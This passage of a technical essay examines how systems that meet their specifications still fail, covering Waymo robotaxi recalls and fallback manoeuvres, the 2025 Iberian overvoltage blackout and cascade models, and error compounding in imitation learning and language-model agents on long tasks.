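| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, pending a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Does not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the recall |

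The school bus problem became public in autumn 2025, after a Waymo car drove past a bus's extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week. It concluded from that figure and its discussions with Waymo that there had probably been other incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, includes the district's request that the cars stay off the road while children travelled to and from school. This would have been a time-of-day restriction, a standard entry in an ODD.

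NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved off too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* says the recall covers software released from 20 August until the 5 November release. The starting date suggests an update may have introduced the fault or made it worse, as the 2021 rewrite did at NATS.

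Waymo believed that its updates had meaningfully improved performance by 17 November (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). But the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said every car had it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The count alone does not show whether the fix worked, since the fleet grew and schools were watching more closely. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later updates may therefore have succeeded where the recalled one did not, although a car can break the rule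 without receiving a citation.

Waymo had similar problems with construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on one day, and that on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones of a lane closure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway trips, updated the software and later resumed them.

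Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. On 6 November a Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department stressed that the incidents had recurred despite the corrective measures taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

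### Adding cases one at a time

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many road situations that are each very rare but together fairly common. Some of Waymo's recalls are hard to explain this way, since school buses, floods, road works and police officers are ordinary parts of driving that human drivers learn about before their test.

In several recalls, the cars also began the right response but did not complete it. They stopped for buses and police officers but set off too soon, and they slowed for floods but did not always stop. Adding "school bus" to a list of cases does not specify when the stop should end, or what the car should do if an ambulance comes up behind it. Fifty such cases form 1,225 possible pairs, and a fifty-first adds 50 more. In the freeway software, one reasonable rule overrode another when the software prioritized another hazard over a construction zone.

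Excluding a condition from the ODD can be as difficult as handling it. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone cannot tell that it has left its ODD, so a rule against construction zones would not have kept it out. Waymo's interim remedies instead exclude conditions it can identify in advance from a map or a forecast, such as freeways and some kinds of weather. This is much more reliable, but it rules out many trips that would have been safe.

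The recalls concern familiar conditions, but there are rare ones too, and finding them by driving gets slower as the common ones run out. Suppose that surprises fall into four groups, each of which causes one surprise in every 100,000 miles, and that engineers perfectly fix each kind as soon as it has happened once. If the surprises occur at random, the shares still unseen are:

| Number of kinds | Each happens once in | Unseen after 100 million miles | Unseen after 200 million miles |
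|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million miles | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 million miles | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 37% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 90% | 82% |

The cars start out encountering 4 surprises per 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the rate falls by two-thirds, to about 1.3. Another 100 million miles reduces it by only a quarter, to about 0.95. If the fleet meanwhile doubles its driving from two million to four million miles a week, the weekly number of surprises rises from 25 to 38, even though there are fewer per mile.

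Waymo's mileage is in this range. Its cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and had passed 200 million by some point in 2026. By the rule of three, even 200 million miles without a particular kind of failure would be compatible with one such failure every 67 million miles.

The crash record over those miles is very good. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives Waymo's figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Case-by-case improvement has evidently not prevented this record and probably contributed to it. A car that is much less likely than a person to crash can still be much more likely to drive between traffic cones.

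An average over millions of ordinary miles gives little weight to failures in one city on one afternoon, and it hides how failures cluster. Seven cars drove between cones on a single day in May, and three entered the same closure on 5 November, although Waymo called the freeway episodes largely isolated incidents. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next will often get it right, but robotaxis that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. This is a common-mode failure across a fleet. Shared software also means that every car benefits at once when Waymo gets it to handle a new case correctly.

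### Fallbacks rely on assumptions too

When a car fails or reaches the edge of its ODD, it should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The industry standard SAE J3016 defines this condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Whether stopping reduces that risk depends on where the car is and who is nearby, so the fallback needs its own environment model.

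*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, stopped, and then moved again. The software had classified the impact as a collision from the side, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but the pedestrian was under the robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California's regulators withdrew Cruise's permission to operate, and the company eventually shut down its robotaxi service.

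A rule to stay still after any impact would have prevented Cruise's car from dragging a person. Waymo's cars stopped during the blackout when they should have moved, and a rule to clear the lane would have kept the intersections open. No rule about movement alone is right in both situations. The car has to detect whether a person is underneath it or traffic is queuing behind it, when something has already gone wrong with its model of its surroundings.

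Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that not every stop qualifies. Under the standard, a Level 4 car has to manage its own fallback, whereas a Level 3 car may hand over to a person. In Smith's view, a robotaxi that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3.

Remote help creates another version of the problem. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote driver to steer it through. If the wireless link fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the car's own software is in conditions it was never meant to handle. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that braking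 in a straight line, the obvious response, can be unsafe on a city street with another vehicle behind.

For example, suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and so needs about 37 metres to stop. That driver avoids hitting the robotaxi only if it brakes at less than about 4.4 metres per second squared. But if a worker is standing 20 metres ahead, the robotaxi has to brake at more than 4.9 to stop in time. No rate of braking prevents both collisions, so the robotaxi has to steer around the worker, and to do that safely it needs to know what is beside it.

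Brettin and colleagues propose fitting a separate fallback system, used only to bring the car to an adequate minimal risk condition, and allowing remote driving only where that system can do so. The ODD would then depend on what the fallback can handle instead of on the quality of the wireless connection, which nobody can guarantee. This seems a better way to set the boundary, because engineers would have to state and test the fallback's assumptions.

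It still treats each car separately. Smith argues that clearing a jam of robotaxis may require moving particular cars before others, which is hard to arrange if the software handles each car in isolation. Pulling over presents the same problem. A street may have room at the kerb for one stopped robotaxi but not for ten, so a fallback that passes every test on a single car can fail when a power cut triggers it in all ten.

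## The 2025 Iberian blackout: protective devices that acted together

Power plants, like robotaxis, have a fallback that can cause trouble when many use it at once. When the voltage gets too high, a plant disconnects from the grid to protect its equipment. On 28 April 2025, so many plants in Spain did this within half a minute that the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's accompanying briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

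### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a circuit. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, so plants have overvoltage relays. These relays measure the voltage and open a circuit breaker when it passes a set level, either immediately or after a short delay.

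Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store energy during one part of each cycle and return it during another. Reactive power, expressed in Mvar, is a measure of this back-and-forth flow. By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, as Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*. The amount it produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. For example, if a line always produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 80 Mvar when fully loaded, it absorbs only 20 Mvar at half the current. It therefore goes from absorbing a net 20 Mvar to producing a net 40 Mvar. This is why sending less power through a grid tends to raise its voltage.

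Conventional plants, such as gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric ones, can measure the voltage and continuously adjust their reactive power to correct it. The inverters that connect solar panels and wind turbines to the grid can do this too. But Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to use a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to the active power a plant delivers. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it delivers, so if its output falls by 100 MW, it absorbs about 20 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high.

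### Half an hour of oscillations

At midday on 28 April, wind and solar plants generated about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage continuously, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power came from.

At 12:03, power and voltage across Iberia began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The grid operator's report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (Red Eléctrica, 2025), traces this to a solar plant in Badajoz province that probably had a control fault. The voltage fluctuated by up to 30 kV in the worst places. At 12:19 a slower, familiar oscillation began, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other about once every five seconds.

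Under an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators switched on extra lines, set a direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power, and reduced Spain's exports. Exports to France fell by 1,300 MW in total, and Red Eléctrica scheduled a 545 MW cut in exports to Portugal. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The extra lines produced reactive power, and the lower exports reduced the current, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Much of the cut in exports came from solar plants in the south, which also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

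The oscillations had also pulled the average voltage down, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. After 12:22, as the voltage rose, they began reconnecting the reactors by hand. They also ordered another gas plant in Andalusia to start, but it needed an hour and a half. By 12:32 they had 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected, and the voltage was below 420 kV. Spain's upper limit was 435 kV, while the limit in the rest of Europe is generally 420 kV.

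### The collapse

Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this removed roughly 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption if the plants had a power factor of 0.98. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW. Demand on local networks rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 or 17 kV in about a minute.

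| Time | Event | Generation lost | Voltage on the 400 kV grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW | About 430 to 435 kV |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW | Rises above 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Many more plants | Rises sharply |
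| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France open | Many more plants | Unstable |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | All remaining generation | Collapses |

The voltages in the first two rows are local readings. Modern Power Systems notes that the Badajoz disconnection may already have affected the highest reading there. The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the output reductions and 27 seconds from the Granada disconnection.

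Each disconnection raised the voltage in two ways. The disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power, which had amounted to 165 Mvar for those behind the Granada transformer. The lines also carried less current and so absorbed less themselves. Albustami and Taha cite figures from the panel's report showing that, just before the voltage rose, plants with a fixed power factor in the south of Spain were absorbing 2,300 Mvar, the connected reactors 1,300, and conventional plants only 74. More than 60 per cent of this absorption would therefore stop if the fixed-power-factor plants disconnected.

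The grid's emergency response then made the overvoltage worse. When lost generation makes the frequency fall, relays cut off some customers so that demand matches supply again. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and cutting it off reduces the current in the lines. Bialek explains that the voltage therefore rose further and more plants disconnected. As in a metastable failure, the feedback no longer depended on the original trigger.

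### Which devices followed the rules?

Much of the equipment worked as the rules required. Wind and solar plants kept a fixed power factor because they were obliged to. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found the automatic load shedding met its requirements. When Iberia fell out of step, relays opened the lines to France, and protective devices kept the disturbance from spreading further into Europe.

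But at least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Some relays had thresholds below the permitted level, and others acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation adds that some relays measured the voltage far from where the plant joined the grid. The number of violations may be higher, because the panel could not establish the cause of most disconnections. In a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the panel explains that plant owners said they had no fault recordings.

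The conventional plants are harder to judge. Spanish rules gave each one a reactive power target that depended on the voltage, and counted the service as delivered if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the target. Several plants met it in less than 75 per cent of samples that morning, but the panel did not declare a breach. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that missed its target paid no penalty.

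Transmission voltages gave little warning of the first large disconnection. The voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV, 4.5 per cent above nominal. The relay was on the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to nominal, and it was set to act without delay at 10 per cent above nominal. Something similar had happened shortly after 11:00, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some substations. Railway transformers at two sites near Zaragoza disconnected, although the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what could have happened elsewhere.

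Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents also did not register the overvoltage, because it counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to part of the panel's report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026).

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica argued in June 2025 that the conventional plants were legally required to regulate voltage and had responded inadequately. After the final report, it denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

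Red Eléctrica's scheduling decisions also reduced the voltage control available. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for 28 April than for any other day it recorded in 2025. pv magazine reports that operators also had no real-time measure of the gap between the reactive power they needed from generators and what they received. Red Eléctrica relied on generators to respond but did not monitor their response, much as Boeing relied on pilots to trim promptly.

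Industry associations replied that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to take part in voltage control (Strategic Energy, 2025). The blackout also revived a political argument about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government denied that these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The evidence supports him, although renewable plants were the first to disconnect in large numbers. Portugal requires its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that the Portuguese grid had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought it down too.

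The panel had no mandate to assign legal responsibility. In April 2026 Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings over alleged "very serious" infringements by Red Eléctrica and "serious" ones by power companies.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Engineers remove each element in turn from a computer model and check that currents and voltages stay within limits. A grid with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 checks. Testing every pair would take 499,500 checks, and testing every group of three would take about 166 million.

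Digital Substation reports that all the grid operators' coordination calculations that morning had found the system N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single element. Red Eléctrica concluded that events had gone far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. The total losses did, but the Granada transformer was a single element carrying 355 MW, about 1 per cent of what Iberia eventually lost. The earlier disconnections partly caused the later ones, so it would be misleading to treat them as separate faults that happened to coincide.

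The usual N-1 check cannot predict these consequences. It compares steady voltages on the transmission network with their limits, but Albustami and Taha point out that it leaves out the settings of relays inside plants or behind their transformers. A loss can pass the check with every transmission voltage below 435 kV and still cause another plant to disconnect. Planners also expect operators to have time to adjust the grid between losses. Here operators had 19 seconds and had to switch the reactors manually.

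The voltage had also started rising before any large element was lost, because many plants changed their output at about the same time. An N-1 check removes one element at a time, so it does not test for this. Even after the event, the panel's steady-state models reproduced only 3 or 4 kV of the 16 or 17 kV rise at Granada, so an N-1 check that started from such a model would have used the wrong voltage.

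### How parts that meet their specifications can fail together

The Spanish rules for plants and the grid resemble a pair of assume-guarantee contracts. Plants had to stay connected at voltages up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid operator could keep the voltage below 435 kV as long as plants stayed connected and kept absorbing reactive power. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, so they appear to fit together.

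The reasoning is circular, though. If an outside disturbance pushes the voltage over the limit, plants can disconnect without breaking their contract. The operator's assumption is then false, so its guarantee no longer applies, and a blackout can occur without either side breaking its contract.

Engineers can keep one disconnection from triggering others by leaving a margin between the highest voltage the grid is allowed to reach and the lowest voltage at which plants may disconnect. The margin has to be larger than the voltage rise that follows a disconnection plus any other rise likely to occur before voltage controls respond. Spain's rules left a margin of 5 kV for some plants and none for others.

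Albustami and Taha tested this kind of failure in an artificial grid of 2,000 connection points, with nearly all protection settings taken from published standards. None of the 57 simulations of the original grid and its milder variants ended in collapse. They then made conditions more like those in Spain by having more plants at a fixed power factor, fewer conventional units and weaker links to neighbouring regions. They also added a surplus of reactive power. In the main run, wind and solar plants reduced their output by 708 MW over 48 seconds. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, another 14 followed within two seconds, and the region separated from the rest of the grid about two seconds later.

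When the same plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, none disconnected. In another run, the simulator kept each plant's reactive absorption in place after the plant disconnected. Only six plants disconnected before the region separated, and separation took 40 seconds instead of four. These results show that such a collapse can happen even if nearly every relay has a standard setting and works correctly. They do not show how likely it is, because Albustami and Taha chose the conditions to reproduce the Spanish event.

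In Spain, the requirements were incomplete, as were the models. Wind and solar plants did not have to respond to voltage, and conventional plants did not have to respond within a set time. The emergency plans also assumed that a crisis would start with too little generation and a falling frequency. The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have stopped the cascade, but that more inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency, could not have kept Iberia synchronized.

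### Branching models of cascades

Ian Dobson and colleagues, who study the statistics of blackouts, model a cascade as a branching process, like a family tree. One initial disconnection causes an average of λ more, each of those causes an average of λ more, and so on. The expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. The total is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a large cascade ends only when it runs out of things to disconnect.

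Outcomes vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further disconnections that each disconnection causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent random events. At λ = 0.9, about 41 per cent of initial disconnections cause no others. Even at λ = 2, about one cascade in five dies out. A grid can therefore survive several incidents and still be close to a major blackout.

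The first three stages in Spain removed 355, 727 and 928 MW, so each was larger than the one before, by factors of 2.0 and 1.3. This suggests a λ above 1, but the test is rough. The voltage was already rising for other reasons, so the Granada disconnection may not have caused all of the next stage. The panel's list of disconnections may also be incomplete, and the figures measure megawatts rather than the number of plants.

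A constant λ is also wrong for this cascade, because λ depended on the voltage. Suppose that each disconnection raises the voltage at the other plants by half a kilovolt. λ is then the average number of plants whose relays are set to act within the next half kilovolt. These invented settings show the effect:

| Voltage | Plants with settings in each kilovolt | λ | Expected total by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
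| 415 to 425 kV | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 425 to 435 kV | 1.8 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Above 435 kV | 4 | 2 | No limit |

If the first plant disconnects at 431 kV, the formula predicts a total of ten disconnections. But ten disconnections raise the voltage by 5 kV, to 436 kV, where each disconnection causes two more. The formula underestimates the cascade because it keeps λ at its starting value. An estimate from past incidents would also be too low if most of them had happened at lower voltages. The railway transformers disconnected that morning without major repercussions, but the Granada transformer disconnected when many relays were closer to their limits.

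The model is still useful for comparing remedies. If fast voltage control halves the rise after each disconnection, λ falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total falls from 10 to 1.8.

Operators could also use relay settings to predict which plants would disconnect. Albustami and Taha's method calculates how much a possible event would raise the voltage at each relay and compares that rise with the relay's remaining margin. In the artificial grid, just before the output reduction that started the collapse, the method flagged that reduction and 45 of 73 other possible events. These included all 33 that caused further disconnections in full simulations.

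The method needs accurate data. When relay thresholds were uncertain by just 1 per cent of nominal voltage, it could not show that any event was safe in two other test grids, and could do so for only one event in a third. In Spain, some thresholds did not match the rules, and operators could not see the output of most small solar installations. The method would probably have found too little data to rule out a cascade, which would still have been a more useful warning than an N-1 check that found the grid secure.

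### Recommendations and progress

The panel's report makes 21 recommendations, according to Digital Substation. The panel wants plants to control voltage wherever possible instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and operators to switch shunt reactors automatically and monitor their reserves of reactive power in real time. It also recommends smoother changes in plants' output, checks on relay settings after every unexpected disconnection, and emergency plans for fast rises in voltage. Small solar installations should be able to stay connected through brief overvoltages.

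The panel also strengthened two recommendations from the investigation of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes of the two events remarkably similar. Weak voltage control was a known danger before the Iberian blackout, although the blackout may have been the first of its kind.

Spain started to change its rules before the panel had finished. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that on 12 June 2025 the authorities revised the voltage control procedure to let renewable plants take part. Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising individual plants to do so. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

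The panel also wants Spain to apply the European limit of 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage up to which plants must stay connected. But the Granada transformer disconnected at 417.9 kV, so the lower limit would provide that margin only if somebody also checks the relays on the far side of each transformer.

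## Imitation learning and language-model agents: how errors grow with task length

The Iberian failure spread from plant to plant, but a single controller can also make its own errors worse, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. This is a particular problem for controllers that learn from examples.

Imitation learning trains a controller on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. Each recording pairs a state, such as a camera image, with the action the expert took. The training program uses these pairs to fit a policy, a rule that turns states into actions. If training stops there, the method is called behaviour cloning. The recordings take the place of a written environment model M, and they cover only the states that the expert visited.

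A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane almost all the time, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road with the car pointing at the kerb. A learner that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the edge, where it has hardly any examples to copy. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further off course. The controller's own errors create this model gap, even though the road has not changed.

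### Cost that grows with the square of the task

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and that in states the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why T appears squared. Assume the worst, that the learner is lost for good after its first mistake and pays the full cost at every remaining step. Before that mistake it has seen only states the expert would have visited, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε. A first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps gives at most

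ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is about half of εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the general bound is 10, and the worst case just described averages about 4.9. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps would double that average to 0.2, but it nearly quadruples the worst-case average, to 18.8. The total cannot exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here.

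Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do behave this badly. In an example they credit to Kääriäinen, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to work from its own predictions. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps at ε = 0.001.

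### DAgger

The same paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples from the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, perhaps with the expert taking some of the turns at first, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

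After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected extra cost of at most uTε plus a term that does not grow with T, where ε is the error rate on the states that the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within five steps, u is about 5, and with ε = 0.001 and T = 100 the main term is 0.5 instead of 10. If a mistake adds cost only at the step where it occurs, u is 1 and the main term is 0.1.

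This comparison is slightly too favourable to DAgger, because the two error rates are measured on different states. DAgger's ε is measured on the states the learner visits, and it may well be larger there, since steering from the edge of the road is probably harder than steering from the middle. At ε = 0.002 and u = 5, the DAgger term is 1, still a tenth of the bound for behaviour cloning.

The gain depends on mistakes being recoverable. If even an expert could not undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the term is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, asking an expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on easier tasks, and it beat earlier methods on both: a 3D kart-racing game with a human expert, and Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

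DAgger also needs someone to supply the answers in step 3, and it has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes, which does little harm in a video game but is dangerous in a car. The new data cover only what happened during the sessions, so if it never snowed while the learner was driving, DAgger adds no examples of snow.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The bound treats each action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between left and right, but a learner that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so its ε would be close to 1. For that learner, the size of the error matters, and so does whether small errors stay small.

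*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitation learner's errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a steady factor at each step. In the tasks it constructs, the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, yet the learner's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with task length.

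Their proof gives the learner two possible systems, each with its own expert, and too little data to tell which one it is in. A small invented example shows how this works. The state of a machine is two numbers, x and y, and the controller chooses a number u at each step. The next state is

- in system A: x′ = −0.5y and y′ = x + 1.2y + u
- in system B: x′ = −0.5y and y′ = x − 1.2y + u

If u is always 0, disturbances in both A and B shrink by roughly 30 per cent a step in the long run. The expert chooses u = −x − 1.2y in A and u = −x + 1.2y in B, which brings y to zero in one step. Suppose every demonstration starts with y = 0. The expert then chooses u = −x, and x and y are both zero from the next step on. The recordings from A and B are identical and contain only states with y = 0.

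The learner has to copy u = −x and guess how u should depend on y, so it chooses u = −x + qy for some q. Each step then multiplies y by 1.2 + q in A and by −1.2 + q in B, and no value of q makes both factors smaller than 1.2 in size. With q = 0, y grows by 20 per cent a step in either system, so a copying error of 0.001 becomes about 9 after 50 steps. With q = −1.2, the error disappears after one step in A but is multiplied by 2.4 in size at every step in B. Always choosing u = 0 would be safe in both systems but would not copy the expert.

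The result assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and cannot practise or ask questions. Its policy must depend only on the current state and be smooth, meaning that similar states get similar actions, and any randomness it adds must be the same in every state. Under these conditions every training algorithm fails, including those that infer the expert's goals from the same recordings. More flexible random policies do better, though Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors still compound to some extent for a broad class of them.

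They tested several methods on one of these difficult systems. Behaviour cloning with an ordinary neural network accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several passes, did better. It improved again when it planned four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the state in between, which robotics engineers call action chunking. Doing nothing and acting at random produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy.

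The invented example shows why chunking helps. When the learner with q = 0 commits to four actions at once, it chooses −x followed by three zeros, based on the recordings. A disturbance of 1 in y then falls to about 0.16 after four steps in either system, because for most of that time the action is zero and the machine settles on its own. If the learner instead chooses a new action at every step, the disturbance grows to 2.1. The drawback of chunking is that the machine cannot react to anything new until the chunk ends, which matters less for a robot folding shirts than for a car in traffic.

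Better data can also limit how much errors compound. If a few demonstrations had started with y away from zero, the expert's response would have shown which system it was. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors compound only to a limited extent in ordinary behaviour cloning when the expert's recordings cover the possible states widely enough and the expert keeps the system stable. If the system is unstable without control and the recordings cover only a narrow range of states, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in errors.

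Compounding errors are a much smaller problem when actions are discrete. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their result with one from Foster and colleagues (2024), who found that task length may not worsen performance at all if training uses the log-loss. This penalty, also used to train language models, grows as the learner gives a lower probability to the expert's action. The result is consistent with the εT² bound, which takes the error per step as given. If only 1 per cent of complete runs contain any departure from the expert, the learner's average extra cost is at most 1 per cent of T, however long the run. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which can lower the error per step as T rises. But Foster and colleagues' result depends on matching the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is possible with words or chess moves but not with steering angles.

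### Even odds at 69 steps

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first stage of training is imitation of human text. An agent is a language model that also acts, for example by running commands and reading the results. Many people have argued that agents must fail at long tasks because their errors compound. The usual argument assumes that any error ruins the task and that each step has the same independent chance p of success, which gives pⁿ for n steps. This falls to a chosen level s when

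n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

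They then measured how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out known instructions.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on. If Qwen3-32B's accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, its chance of having made no errors would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 per cent.

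### Models that repeat their own mistakes

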